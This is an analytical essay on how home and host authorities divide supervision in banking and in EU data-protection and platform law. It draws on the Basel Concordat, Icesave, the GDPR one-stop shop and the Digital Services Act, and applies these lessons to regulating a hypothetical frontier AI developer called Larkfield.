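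Governments could try either with AI. A host could insist on a separate local service that it could supervise and switch off, although a subsidiary like Larkfield's in Dublin, with contracts and no engineers, would not be enough. Governments could also create an international authority, which would consider the harm in every country. But Beck and colleagues warn that a supranational supervisor may know less about a bank than a national one. An international AI authority might likewise know less about Larkfield than the company's home authority, which would have the best information but a poor incentive to use it.

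### What carries over to AI

The main lesson for AI is that a home regulator's strictness may depend on who owns the developer's shares. In *Post-Crisis Reversal in Banking and Insurance Integration*, Schoenmaker (2013) attributes the national bias in the financial crisis to governments and supervisors answering to their own parliaments. An American AI regulator would similarly answer to Congress. If most of Larkfield's shareholders are American and most of its users are not, the bank research suggests that its home regulator would be lenient. If foreign funds bought most of the company, that regulator might become stricter.

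Other parts of the research do not transfer so easily:

- **Measurement.** The supervisor in the model learns the bank's chance of success before deciding, and traders put a daily price on its default. Nobody can measure the danger of an AI model so precisely, so nobody could repeat the test on AI regulators.
- **Who is exposed.** A bank's depositors and borrowers appear in its accounts. A model can harm people in a country where its developer has no customers, so the hosts' share of the harm is harder to estimate and may be larger.
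- **Reversibility.** A government can lift a pause on a model within days, whereas closing a bank is usually final. Mistaken strictness may therefore cost less with AI, at least if the pause is short.
- **Strategic value.** The bank model has no term for military advantage or international rivalry, which could make a home government value its developers far above their profits.

### Capture, champions and customers

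Regulatory capture is the tendency of officials to favour the companies they regulate. Wills admits that supervision is prone to it, because supervisors spend much of their time with a company's staff and could earn far more by joining them. Beck and colleagues see signs of it in Belgium, where regulators let the bank Fortis join a large takeover in 2007 although its solvency was already in doubt. A home authority can rotate its supervisors between companies and make them wait before taking jobs in the industry. These rules reduce the temptation but cannot remove it when there are few companies to rotate between.

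Even honest supervisors have a reason to delay. VoxEU's *Fighting financial protectionism* observes that bank supervisors tend to put off acting in the hope that times will improve, and recommends having a separate body deal with failing banks. The officials who had approved Larkfield's model would have to admit a mistake to suspend it, so a home state might do better to let other officials decide.

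A home government may also protect a developer as a national champion, a company whose success it treats as the country's own. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argued in TNW's report that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Such a government would be slow to stop a model at home, but it might be quick to restrict the model abroad. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required licences before Anthropic could release its two most advanced models to any foreign person, as the University of Surrey recounts in advice to mid-sized countries. Such an order is meant to burden mainly foreigners, so the home state has less reason to be careful with it. Host governments have champions too, and a host government might call Larkfield's model dangerous in order to help a local rival.

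The home government may be one of the developer's most important users. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, reports that the June executive order allows the US government to receive a voluntary preview of certain models before any other trusted partner. Officials could use the preview to look for dangers, but it also gives them a head start in using the model. If the armed forces or intelligence agencies came to depend on the model, a regulator who wanted to suspend it would have to overrule other parts of the government.

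Host states can face this problem too. The Tribune reports that frontier AI helped the British government find and fix more than a thousand weaknesses in its computer systems during two pilot projects. If a ministry relied on Larkfield's model for that work, suspending the model during a cyberattack would remove one of the ministry's defences.

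## How do bank supervisors divide home and host authority?

Bank supervisors have spent fifty years working out what a host can do when it does not trust the home authority. They wrote most of their rules after a bank failed in a way the existing rules did not cover.

### Two early failures

In June 1974 the German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a bank in Cologne, at the end of the working day. Other banks had already paid Herstatt in marks but never received the dollars they were due in New York, where it was still morning. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten rich countries responded by setting up the Basel Committee of bank supervisors. Its first agreement, the *Report on the supervision of banks' foreign establishments* (1975), set out guidelines for cooperation between national authorities and became known as the Concordat.

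In 1982 Banco Ambrosiano of Milan collapsed, along with its Luxembourg holding company, which had borrowed heavily from foreign banks. Italy protected the depositors in Milan but not the holding company's creditors. Luxembourg had not supervised the holding company because it did not count as a bank there.

The Basel Committee's *Principles for the Supervision of Banks' Foreign Establishments* (1983) replaced the first Concordat. Supervisors agreed that every foreign bank office should be adequately supervised. They identified gaps in supervision arising from holding companies and from firms that one country treats as banks and another does not. Under the principles, a host that considers a bank's home supervision inadequate should discourage the bank from operating in its territory, forbid it if the law allows, or set conditions on its operations.

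### Branches, subsidiaries and the whole bank

A foreign branch has no legal existence apart from its parent bank, so the two fail together, while a subsidiary has its own capital and accounts under the host's law. The 1983 text divides the work accordingly:

| What supervisors check | Branch | Subsidiary |
|---|---|---|
| Solvency: whether the bank's assets exceed its debts | Mainly the home authority | Home and host authorities jointly |
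| Liquidity: whether it can pay what it owes today | Mainly the host authority | Mainly the host authority |
| Foreign-exchange risk | Both | Both |

The home authority also watches the liquidity of the group as a whole, because head office often controls a branch's cash.

Supervisors call this view of the whole bank consolidated supervision. Suppose a parent bank has 100 of its shareholders' money and puts 60 of it into a foreign subsidiary. The parent's accounts show capital of 100 and the subsidiary's show 60, which looks like 160, but the group has only 100 to absorb losses. A supervisor who sees only one set of accounts will miss this double counting. They will also miss a borrower who owes a moderate amount to each of ten subsidiaries but a dangerous amount to the group.

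Consolidated supervision supplements the host's supervision. The Basel Committee wrote that it does not reduce the host's responsibility for the offices on its territory.

### BCCI and the host's right to refuse

Despite these guidelines, no single supervisor oversaw the whole of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI). Its holding company was in Luxembourg, its two main banks were in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and its managers ran much of the business from London. Regulators in several countries closed BCCI in July 1991 after finding massive fraud.

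A year later supervisors turned parts of the Concordat into rules that they expected each other to follow. The Basel Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) has four:

1. Every international bank should have a home authority that is capable of consolidated supervision.
2. A bank needs the consent of both its home authority and the host authority before it opens an office abroad.
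3. Home authorities should have the right to gather information from their banks' foreign offices, by inspection or other means.
4. If the host authority is not satisfied on any of these points, it can restrict the bank or refuse it entry.

The host judges a home authority by its legal powers, administrative practice and past conduct. It gives some credit to an authority that falls short but is working to improve. If the authority is not trying to improve, the host should keep the bank out. The host may still admit the bank under restrictions, but it must then supervise the local offices properly itself and cannot leave the risk to others.

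The standards also cover banks like BCCI that are incorporated in one country and managed from another. If either authority thinks the usual division of work does not suit a particular bank, it must open talks with the other on which of them is better placed to lead. If it does nothing, it has accepted the usual division. Larkfield's regulators would need a similar rule to decide whether Ireland or the United States should lead.

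These rules are not legally binding. *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), an article in an American law journal, argued that the rules did not significantly improve regulation because they would be hard to apply and left gaps that a bank could use. The Basel Committee's *The Supervision of Cross-Border Banking* (1996) proposed ways to overcome obstacles that supervisors had met in practice.

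The United States adopted a similar test in the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act of 1991. A foreign bank needs the Federal Reserve's approval to open a US branch, and the Federal Reserve considers whether the bank's home authority supervises it as a whole. GAO's *International Banking* considers whether other countries could use the Act as a model.

### Icesave

Under the 1992 standards, the host decides which foreign banks may enter. But in the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends the EU's single market to Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein, a bank licensed in one member country can open a branch in any other without the host's authorisation. The home authority monitors the bank's solvency, and the home country's guarantee scheme insures its depositors.

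Landsbanki, one of Iceland's three large banks, used this freedom in October 2006 to offer online savings accounts in Britain under the name Icesave. It opened a similar business in the Netherlands in May 2008. The Special Investigation Commission's *Deposits in Financial Institutions in Branches Abroad* (2010), part of the Icelandic parliament's inquiry into the crisis, says Landsbanki used a branch because a branch could send deposits home more easily than a subsidiary. British rules restricted how much money a subsidiary could pass to the rest of its group. Another Icelandic bank, Kaupthing, put its British savings accounts in a subsidiary after journalists began asking about Iceland's guarantee fund. *The Times* reported in July 2008 that the fund held £88 million to cover deposits of £13.6 billion.

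Iceland's supervisor was responsible for Landsbanki's London branch. Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) was responsible only for the branch's liquidity, and until May 2008 it left that to Iceland's supervisor too. The FSA then required Landsbanki to keep a reserve at the Bank of England. In July it asked Landsbanki to move Icesave into a British subsidiary by the end of the year and to keep deposits below £5 billion. Landsbanki refused the limit, then accepted it in principle when the FSA threatened to use its powers. But it never moved Icesave, which would have meant transferring assets as well as deposits.

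Relations between the two supervisors worsened as the danger grew. On 19 September the Icelandic authority complained that the FSA was not cooperating, and asked to be consulted before the FSA sent Landsbanki any more decisions. Six days later the FSA wrote to the bank, asserting its own legal responsibility for the branch's liquidity.

On Friday 3 October the FSA ordered Landsbanki to raise its reserve to 20% of instant-access deposits by Monday. Customers withdrew £318 million over the weekend, and the FSA demanded another £200 million by Monday morning. The Icesave websites stopped working on Monday. On Tuesday Landsbanki collapsed and the Icelandic supervisor took it over.

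The British order may have hastened Landsbanki's collapse, but the bank had other troubles that week. On 29 September the Icelandic government announced that it was taking 75% of a rival bank, Glitnir, which alarmed depositors. On the same Friday as the FSA's order, the European Central Bank cut the amount it would lend to Landsbanki, a move Landsbanki's chief executive later called a "knockout". The ECB relented on Sunday.

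### The freezing order

On 8 October, the day after the collapse, the British Treasury froze Landsbanki's assets in the United Kingdom. It made the order at 10.00 and brought it into force at 10.10, according to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Landsbanki Freezing Order 2008* (2008). The Treasury complained that Iceland had guaranteed deposits in Icelandic branches and was using the bank's assets to protect only Icelandic savers.

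The Treasury relied on the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, and many Icelanders took the name of the Act as an insult. The *Twenty-Ninth Report* (2008) of the House of Lords Select Committee on Merits of Statutory Instruments pointed out that the part the Treasury used does not mention terrorism. It lets the Treasury freeze funds if it reasonably believes that a foreign government or resident has damaged the British economy, or is likely to. The British government judged for itself whether this test was met. According to the EFTA Court's *Judgment of the Court* (2013), the freezing order for a time also covered Landsbanki-related funds that the home authorities, Iceland's central bank and financial supervisor, held in Britain.

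The freeze lasted eight months. Iceland took advice from a British law firm on whether it could overturn the order, according to the Government of Iceland's *Statement Concerning Legal Proceedings Against UK Authorities* (2009). The British government has always denied that the freeze caused further damage, maintaining in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2012) that the order had no direct impact on the failure of Kaupthing or its British subsidiary.

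A bank's legal form affected what the Treasury could do. In the same week, it used a new banking law to move the retail deposits of Kaupthing's British subsidiary and of Heritable Bank, a British subsidiary of Landsbanki, to the Dutch-owned bank ING Direct. Their customers kept their accounts. The Treasury could not use the law for Icesave because it applied only to British companies, and Icesave was a branch of Landsbanki.

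The subsidiary structure gave the host control over the outcome, but the British compensation scheme still paid about £3 billion to move the two banks' deposits, and the Treasury added about £600 million.

### Who paid the depositors?

The British government made sure retail savers at Icesave got all their money back. The Dutch government paid up to €100,000 per depositor. Both then claimed the minimum guarantee of about €20,000 per depositor from Iceland, whose guarantee fund was nearly empty. Brussels Report, an opinion site, puts these claims at roughly €4 billion plus interest. Icelandic voters twice rejected a negotiated settlement in referendums.

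The EFTA Surveillance Authority, which polices EEA law in Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein, took Iceland to the EFTA Court. It lost on every count, and the EFTA Court's *Application of the EFTA Surveillance Authority in the Case of Icesave Dismissed* (2013) summarises why:

- The directive on deposit guarantees, as it stood in 2008, required Iceland to set up a guarantee scheme. It did not require the state to pay if a crisis on this scale overwhelmed the scheme.
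- Iceland had moved domestic deposits to a new bank before its supervisor made the declaration that triggered the guarantee. The directive's ban on discrimination therefore did not apply to the transfer.
- The Authority had asked only for the minimum payment, and not for equal treatment of foreign and Icelandic savers. The general ban on discrimination could not create a duty to pay an amount that would still have left them unequal.

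The last two points leave open whether Iceland had treated foreign savers fairly overall. Sanchez-Graells, a law professor, criticised the judgment in *A bunch of perfectly useless deposit-guarantee schemes will do* (2013) for weakening deposit guarantees across the EEA. Iceland argued in its defence that automatic state liability could bankrupt a country. This is plausible, since *The Times* put the deposits that the fund covered at twice the size of the Icelandic economy.

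Icesave was therefore an extreme case of the problem that both Schoenmaker and Beck et al. describe, in which the home state bears too small a share of the losses to act in everyone's interest. Iceland also could not afford to do what its foreign depositors expected, however willing it was. A host that relies on a home authority needs to know whether that authority has the means to act.

### The EU's emergency clause

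EU banking law has long let a host act first in an emergency. Better Regulation, a legal information service, reproduces an older clause from an earlier directive. The present version is Article 43 of the European Union's *Directive 2013/36/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013). They differ in several ways:

| | Older clause | Article 43 |
|---|---|---|
| When the host can act | In an emergency | In an emergency, while it waits for the home authority to act |
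| What it can protect | The interests of depositors, investors and other customers | The collective interests of depositors, investors and clients in the host state, against financial instability that seriously threatens them |
| Limits | The measure must be necessary | The measure must be necessary and proportionate, and must not favour local creditors |
| Whom it must tell | The European Commission, the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the other countries concerned, at the earliest opportunity | The same bodies, without undue delay |
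| Who reviews it | The Commission, which can order the host to change or end the measure | The EBA, if the home state or another affected state objects |

Under the ordinary procedure in Article 41, the host reports a problem to the home authority, which must deal with it without delay. If the host thinks the home authority has not done so, it can go to the EBA. Article 43 lets the host skip these steps and, for example, suspend a branch's payments. The host does not have to give notice before it acts, but it must give the bank its reasons. If the EBA takes up an objection, it must make any decision within 24 hours. The Commission must be told of the measure but no longer reviews it.

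Article 43 sets no fixed time limit on the host state's measures, but the host must end a measure that has become obsolete. A measure also lapses once the home state's authorities or courts take formal steps to reorganise the bank.

This automatic expiry would have been a problem for Britain in October 2008, when it acted because it objected to Iceland's handling of Landsbanki. If Iceland's takeover of the bank had counted as a reorganisation, a measure under today's Article 43 would have lapsed just when Britain thought it needed it. The clause works well when the home authority is slow, but badly when that authority acts promptly and favours its own people. EU law partly addresses this with its rule against favouring local creditors, but Article 43 applies that rule to the host's measures, so a host would have to challenge the home state's measures by another route.

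The European Banking Authority's 24-hour decision is probably the most useful part for AI. It lets the host state act at once and gives the home state a quick answer from a third party. But it works only if both states have already accepted the Authority's power to decide, and no such body exists for frontier developers.

### Keeping capital at home

After 2008, many host authorities decided that a foreign bank should have money in the host country before a crisis began. The FSA had sought much the same thing when it pressed Landsbanki to form a subsidiary.

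The Federal Reserve made this a general rule in 2014, requiring any foreign bank with at least $50 billion of American assets outside its branches to place its American subsidiaries under a single American holding company. That company had to meet capital requirements much like those for American banks. During the crisis the Federal Reserve had lent heavily to the American offices of foreign banks, and it did not want to rely again on a distant parent or on another country's taxpayers. The rule also gave it one American company to supervise, with directors it could summon.

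Local capital requirements raise a bank's costs because money it must keep in one country cannot cover a loss in another. Suppose a bank has subsidiaries in four countries, each of which could lose $10 billion in a bad year, but no more than two are likely to have a bad year together. If the bank can move capital freely, it needs $20 billion. If every host country requires enough local capital to cover its own subsidiary's losses, the bank needs $40 billion. If capital costs 5 percentage points a year more than borrowing, the extra $20 billion costs the bank $1 billion a year, some of which its customers will pay through higher loan rates.

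The local rule can also make the group weaker. If one subsidiary loses $15 billion, its own $10 billion is not enough, and the other three hosts may refuse to release the capital held in their countries. The pooled bank, with half as much capital, would have survived the same loss. When every host applies the local rule, each is safer from trouble elsewhere, but it is harder for the bank to cover losses in any one country.

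A bank can avoid some of the cost by shrinking its subsidiaries or doing more business through branches, which the American rule leaves outside the holding company. Landsbanki chose to operate through a branch in London. A host that regulates subsidiaries more strictly than branches should expect more branches.

### Colleges and crisis groups

Supervisors have also tried to avoid such rules by planning together. A supervisory college is a standing group of the home and host authorities that oversee one bank. After the 2008 crisis, governments set up colleges for all the large international banks. They also added crisis management groups, in which the authorities that would handle a bank's failure agree in advance on how to handle it.

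Cross-border supervision had a poor early record. From the late 1980s BCCI had a college of supervisors from Luxembourg, Britain and several other countries, but the bank's fraud continued until 1991. The supervisors could exchange information, but none had authority over the whole bank. In September 2008 Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed to rescue the bank Fortis jointly. Within a week the Dutch government had bought the Dutch parts, and the three countries broke the bank up along national lines.

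Credit Suisse was the first test of a crisis management group on a bank of global importance. Swiss, American and British authorities had spent years preparing a plan that would wipe out the shareholders and turn the bank's bonds into new capital. When depositors fled in March 2023, the Swiss arranged over a weekend for UBS, the country's other large bank, to buy Credit Suisse with government support instead of using the plan.

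That October, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, concluded that the joint plan had been a workable alternative. It also found unresolved legal problems, including how to convert bonds held by American investors without breaching US securities law. The home authority and its partners had developed the plan over years of meetings, but the home authority chose a different course, and its partners had no vote.

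No major host froze Credit Suisse's local assets as Britain had frozen Landsbanki's. The crisis group probably helped, since the hosts knew the bank and the people in charge of it. But the sale protected depositors everywhere, so the hosts had little reason to seize anything. No crisis group has yet faced a failure in which the home state saved only its own depositors, which would be a better test.

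### What AI developers do not have

Much of this system works because banks hold money, and capital absorbs a bank's losses directly. With AI, capital can only pay for harm after it happens. If Brazil made Larkfield keep $1 billion in São Paulo, the money could compensate victims of fraud, and the threat of losing it might make the company more careful, but it would not stop the model from helping another criminal.

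A bank's subsidiary can also keep operating after its parent fails. ING could take over Heritable's deposits in a day because any bank can run savings accounts. A Brazilian subsidiary of Larkfield could operate alone only if it had a copy of the weights, its own computers and engineers who could repair the model. If the flaw was in the model, the Brazilian copy would have it too.

The entry test in the 1992 standards works only where firms need permission to enter. A bank needs permission to open a branch, at least outside the EEA, while a developer can serve a new country over the internet without it. A host that wanted to refuse models from badly supervised developers would first have to require a licence. It would also struggle to follow the rule that a host which admits such a firm must supervise it alone. A bank supervisor can do that using the local accounts, but most governments have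 neither the staff nor the access to test a frontier model.

The FSA and the Icelandic authority disagreed bitterly about Landsbanki, but both could count the cash in its London branch. Brazil and the United States would have no comparable figure for Larkfield's model.

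## How does the EU's lead-authority system handle emergencies?

Like Larkfield, the companies that European data-protection regulators oversee have offices in a few places and users everywhere, so they are a much closer comparison than banks. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, one national authority leads the oversight of each company, but any other authority can act alone for a short time in an emergency. The rules also cover the EEA countries outside the EU, including Norway.

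### The one-stop shop

The EU calls this arrangement the one-stop shop, because a company deals mainly with one authority. Suppose people in Germany complain that Larkfield trains its models on their private conversations. The case would go through five steps:

1. Under Article 56, the lead is the authority of the member state where Larkfield has its main establishment. This is normally its central administration in the EU, unless another EU office decides why and how the company uses personal data.
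2. Under Article 60, the lead authority investigates, shares what it finds with the other authorities concerned, and sends them a draft decision.
3. The others have four weeks to object. They must show that the draft would put people's rights at significant risk. If the lead revises the draft, they have another two weeks.
4. If the lead rejects an objection, Article 65 sends the dispute to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which all the national authorities sit. The Board has a month to reach a two-thirds majority and can take a second month. After that, a simple majority is enough.
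5. The lead adopts a final decision that follows the Board's ruling.

Larkfield might have no lead authority, because its Dublin subsidiary only signs contracts. In February 2024 the Board advised that an EU headquarters counts as a main establishment only if it makes the decisions about personal data and can have them carried out. If no EU office meets this test, the company has no lead authority and every national authority can act against it separately, as Italy's did against ChatGPT in 2023. The test would therefore prevent a company from obtaining a lead authority merely by placing three directors in Dublin, at least if the Board looked closely at what they did.

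Most of the disputes that made the system well known concern Ireland, where Meta, Google and other American companies have their European headquarters. In December 2020 the Irish authority circulated a draft decision on whether WhatsApp, which Meta owns, had told users enough about their data. The Board settled the resulting dispute in July 2021, according to EFDPO's *EDPB adopts Art. 65 decision regarding WhatsApp Ireland* (2021). The Irish authority had proposed a fine of at most €50 million and eventually imposed €225 million.

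A larger dispute concerned behavioural advertising, or choosing adverts for people by tracking what they do online. Ireland was willing to accept Meta's argument that its contract with users allowed it to use their data this way. Authorities from ten countries objected, and in December 2022 the Board rejected the argument. Ireland then fined Meta €210 million over Facebook and €180 million over Instagram, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta fined 390 million for unlawful processing of personal data* reports. Four months later the Board told Ireland to fine Meta for sending Europeans' data to the United States, according to NE Herald's *Facebook fined 1.2 billion euro over mishandling of users' data*.

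In these cases the other authorities thought the lead authority was too lenient, as Beck and colleagues' bank model would predict when few of the affected users live in its country. But only contested drafts reach the Board, so the disputes may exaggerate the difference between Ireland and the rest.

### Acting without the lead

Article 66 of the GDPR lets an authority bypass the one-stop shop in exceptional circumstances when it sees an urgent need to protect people in its own territory. Its order can apply only in that territory and for at most three months. The authority must promptly give its reasons to the other authorities concerned, the Board and the European Commission, but it does not need their permission.

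If the authority wants final measures, it can ask the Board for an urgent binding decision. The Board is supposed to decide within two weeks, by simple majority. Under another article, the law presumes that a matter is urgent if the lead authority fails to answer a formal request for assistance within a month.

Compared with a host state using the emergency clause in banking law, a data-protection authority has a firmer deadline and a slower referee.

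### Hamburg against Facebook

In January 2021 WhatsApp announced new terms of service, and it eventually gave users until 15 May to accept them. The data-protection authority in Hamburg, where Facebook has its German office, concluded that Facebook was already using some German WhatsApp users' data for its own purposes. On 10 May it banned Facebook from doing so, and on 7 June it asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for final measures, according to Allen & Overy's *EDPB's first urgent binding decision*.

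The Board refused on 12 July. In the summary of its decision, the EDPB (2021) found it highly likely that Facebook was using WhatsApp data for security and to improve its products. But WhatsApp's notices to users, the companies' written commitments and their submissions contradicted one another, and the Board could not determine with certainty what Facebook was doing. It had even less information about marketing.

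Hamburg also failed to show urgency. It could not show that Ireland had left a formal request unanswered, so the legal presumption of urgency did not apply. The new terms had much the same problems as the old ones, and the Board did not think adopting them was enough to justify emergency measures. It asked Ireland to investigate as a priority.

The Board's refusal left Hamburg's temporary ban in place, and the ban could run until 10 August. Hamburg could therefore act for three months on evidence too weak for a permanent order.

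### Norway against Meta

On 14 July 2023 the Norwegian authority, Datatilsynet, banned Meta from using Norwegians' data for behavioural advertising on the basis of a contract or Meta's own "legitimate interest", though Meta could still ask users for consent. The ban took effect on 4 August, but Meta did not comply, and Datatilsynet fined it one million kroner a day from 14 August, according to The Local's *Norway to fine Facebook owner Meta one million kroner a day* (2023). The daily fine was about $93,000, which equalled roughly 22 seconds of Meta's revenue that year.

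Meta asked the Oslo District Court to suspend the ban, but the court refused on 6 September, as JURIST's *Norway court upholds ban on Meta Platforms' behavioral marketing* (2023) reported. Three weeks later, Datatilsynet asked the Board to extend the ban beyond Norway. The Board agreed on 27 October and instructed Ireland to impose a ban across the EEA, which Ireland did on 10 November.

The two cases differed mainly in what Ireland had already done, as the account of the second by the EDPB (2023) shows:

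| | Hamburg, 2021 | Norway, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of a breach | Likely, but the companies' statements conflicted | Irish decisions of December 2022 had already found one, and Meta had not shown that it had complied |
| Requests to Ireland | No proof that Ireland had ignored a formal request | Ireland missed the deadline for answering one |
| Reason not to wait | New terms much like the old ones | Continuing breach, with a risk of serious and irreparable harm |
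| Result | Irish investigation | Ban across the EEA |

Meta had shown people behavioural adverts for years before Norway's order, which was urgent largely because Meta had not obeyed earlier decisions and Ireland had not replied. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Norwegian Decision Banning Behavioral Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* called the order a misuse of the urgency procedure. This criticism has some force if the procedure exists only for new dangers. But if a host authority had to wait for a new danger, a lead authority could leave an old one in place indefinitely by not enforcing its own decisions.

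A government worried about an AI model in the week of its release would be in Hamburg's position. It might have good reason to expect harm, but the developer's documents would be incomplete and no earlier decision would have established a breach. Under the Board's standard of proof, it could probably get a short local suspension, but no permanent or wider measure.

Norway's success also had limits:

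- **Fines.** In June 2024 Norway's Privacy Board, which hears appeals from Datatilsynet, ruled that the authority had no power to impose daily fines in such a case. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Privacy Board ruling stating that DPA cannot impose daily fines*, the ban itself remained in effect. Datatilsynet had been entitled to give the order but not to fine Meta each day for ignoring it.
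- **Timing.** The three-month ban ran out on 3 November, a week before Ireland adopted the final one. The Board took a month to decide and gave Ireland two weeks to act.
- **Substance.** The EEA-wide ban covered only two legal grounds. Before the Board published its decision, Meta had announced a paid version of Facebook and Instagram without adverts, as the National Law Review notes, and it treated users who chose the free version as having consented. It could therefore go on showing them behavioural adverts while regulators argued about whether the consent was genuine.

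### Was Ireland the bottleneck?

By the time Hamburg began its case in 2021, other European authorities seemed to be losing patience with Ireland (Meyer, 2021, *Hamburg privacy watchdog moves to block expanded WhatsApp data transfers to Facebook*). That September the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated that 98% of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland were unresolved.

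The Irish Data Protection Commission reported the following year that it had concluded 65% of the cross-border complaints it had handled as lead authority between May 2018 and the end of 2021. This is very different from the earlier figure, but they could both be right because they count different things. Many complaints end in a settlement with the complainant, which closes the file without deciding whether the company may treat everyone else the same way.

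Ireland has the mismatch of interests that economists worry about. It has little more than 1% of the EU's population, and so a similar share of the people a privacy breach might harm, while foreign multinationals pay most of its corporation tax. But this does not prove that its regulator, the Data Protection Commission, held back. The regulator is independent of the Irish government, and it had to build cases against companies with far larger legal budgets.

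Procedural obstacles also caused delay, and a more determined lead authority would have faced them too. McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* attributes the delay to differences between national procedures and between the authorities' approaches. The GDPR had left many procedural questions to national law, so two countries might disagree about whether a complaint was admissible or when a company could see the file.

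The clearest evidence against Ireland is that it resisted the Board's instructions. In the advertising cases, the Board told Ireland to open a further investigation into Meta. Ireland asked the EU's General Court to annul the instruction, and the court ruled against it two years later, in January 2025.

### Deadlines for the lead

In 2025 the EU agreed a regulation on procedure that will apply from 2 April 2027, according to Arthur Cox's *Cross-Border Processing Complaints* (2025). The European Parliament and Council's *Additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025) keeps the one-stop shop but sets deadlines for the lead authority. The authority that receives a complaint has six weeks to pass it on, and the presumed lead has six weeks to accept it or refer a dispute about who should lead. The lead must then circulate a summary of the main issues within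 three months and a draft decision within 15 months. It can extend the 15-month deadline once, by up to 12 months, if the case is complex.

A late decision by the lead authority is still valid, so the main sanction for delay is that another authority can use its emergency power. When the lead extends its deadline, another authority can warn it that people need protection. If the lead then misses the extended deadline, the law presumes urgency, and the authority that gave the warning can impose a provisional measure in its own territory.

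With every permitted delay, this presumption would arise about 30 months after the complaint. It will help against a lead that neglects a case for years, as in Norway's dispute, but not against a fast-moving danger. It also seems not to cover a lead that misses the first deadline without asking for more time, because it applies only if the lead has extended its deadline. Other authorities could still use Article 66 in that case, but they would have to prove the urgency.

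The regulation also tightens the emergency procedure. An authority must ask the Board for final measures at least four weeks before its provisional order expires, which leaves it about two months to build its case. Hamburg and Norway both asked early enough to meet this deadline. The request must include the lead authority's views. If the Board decides that final measures are needed, the responsible authority must adopt them before the provisional order expires, a requirement that would have prevented the week-long gap in November 2023.

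### Online services and the country of origin

EU law gave the home state an even stronger position over online services such as shops, search engines and social networks. Under the country-of-origin rule in the E-Commerce Directive of 2000, a service has to follow the rules of the member state where it is established, and other member states generally may not restrict it. The rule includes no equivalent of the Board, in which other countries can outvote the home authority.

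Under an exception in Article 3 of the directive, a host state can take proportionate measures against a particular service that harms, or seriously threatens, public policy, public health, public security or consumers. It must first ask the home state to deal with the problem, and it can go ahead only if the home state does nothing or too little. It must also notify the home state and the European Commission before it acts. In an urgent case it can skip these steps, but it must then notify both as soon as possible and explain the urgency. The Commission reviews the measure and can ask the host state to withdraw it.

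Austria tried to use the exception more broadly. A law it passed in 2020 required large platforms, wherever in the EU they were based, to set up procedures for reporting and checking illegal content. Google, Meta and TikTok, all established in Ireland, objected, and in November 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in their favour in *Google Ireland*. The exception covers measures against a given service, and the court held that a general rule for a whole category of services is not such a measure.

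The court reasoned in part that a host state cannot ask the home state to deal with a service, as the directive requires, unless it knows which service and which home state are involved. But a general law applies to companies that nobody has yet identified. The court also thought that general laws in every host state would undermine the mutual trust on which the directive rests, because each platform would again have to follow up to 27 sets of rules.

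If governments adopted the same principle for AI, Brazil could suspend Larkfield's model after finding that criminals were using it against Brazilian banks, but it could not use its emergency power to ban every model that scored above some level on a hacking test. This limit would stop a host state from turning the power into a second system of regulation. But the power could be too narrow if several developers released models with the same dangerous ability in one month, since Brazil would have to make a separate case against each.

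### Moving the largest platforms to Brussels

The Digital Services Act of 2022 divides supervision according to a platform's size. Most platforms are supervised by the member state where they have their main establishment. If authorities elsewhere suspect a breach, they can ask the home authority to investigate, and it must normally respond within two months. They can refer disagreements to the Commission.

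The Commission supervises platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. It alone enforces their duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as threats to elections or to children's health. It shares enforcement of their other duties with the home state, which can act on a breach only if the Commission has not opened a case about it. National authorities can still order a platform to remove particular illegal posts where their own law allows it.

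The Commission can also impose interim measures on these platforms, under much the same conditions as for AI models. It came close to doing so in April 2024, after TikTok launched TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, in France and Spain. The Commission feared the rewards would be addictive, particularly for children. On 22 April it announced it intended to suspend them, and two days later TikTok suspended them itself. By August TikTok had made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU permanently.

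TikTok's European base is in Ireland, so under the country-of-origin rule France and Spain would normally have had to ask Ireland to act first. The Commission could act in both countries at once. It has been much slower to finish contested cases. It opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and did not impose a fine, its first under the Digital Services Act, until December 2025.

### Did home leadership fail?

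The EU moved supervision of the largest platforms to the Commission partly because negotiators were dissatisfied with how home states had handled it. They had watched the disputes over Ireland's role as a home state for several years and chose not to repeat the arrangement for companies of the same kind. The AI Act later gave the Commission similar control over the most capable models.

The Digital Services Act's preamble mainly gives reasons of scale for having the Commission supervise very large platforms. When such a platform breaks the rules, it affects people in many countries, and the breach can be hard to identify. Those reasons would apply even if every home authority were diligent. The systemic-risk duties were also new, so no home authority had tried and failed to enforce them. The Commission charges the platforms a yearly fee for their supervision, so the taxpayers of one small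 country do not bear the cost.

The EU also kept the home state's authority in the lead in most other cases. Smaller platforms stayed under their home states' oversight, and in data protection, where complaints were strongest, legislators set deadlines instead of creating a central regulator. MediaLaws' *New EU Procedural Rules for Cross-Border Cases* describes cross-border cases as often slow and fragmented. The new timetable is based on the assumption that a lead authority can do better if the other authorities can see when it is late.

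Home leadership worked badly specifically where one small state led on many of the largest companies, most of the affected people lived elsewhere, and the other authorities had to wait years for a draft before they could overrule it. An American authority leading on frontier developers would have more staff than Ireland's did and many more of the users at home, but most of the world's users would still be abroad. Those users would also lack a body that could order the lead authority to act, which Norway had.

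## When have states acted before the home authority on aircraft, ships and medicines?

A country that doubts another's judgment about an aircraft can bar it from its own airspace, as dozens of countries did with the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 before the United States grounded it. But no international body can order the home authority to ground an aircraft, so aviation has no equivalent of the Board that backed Norway against Meta.

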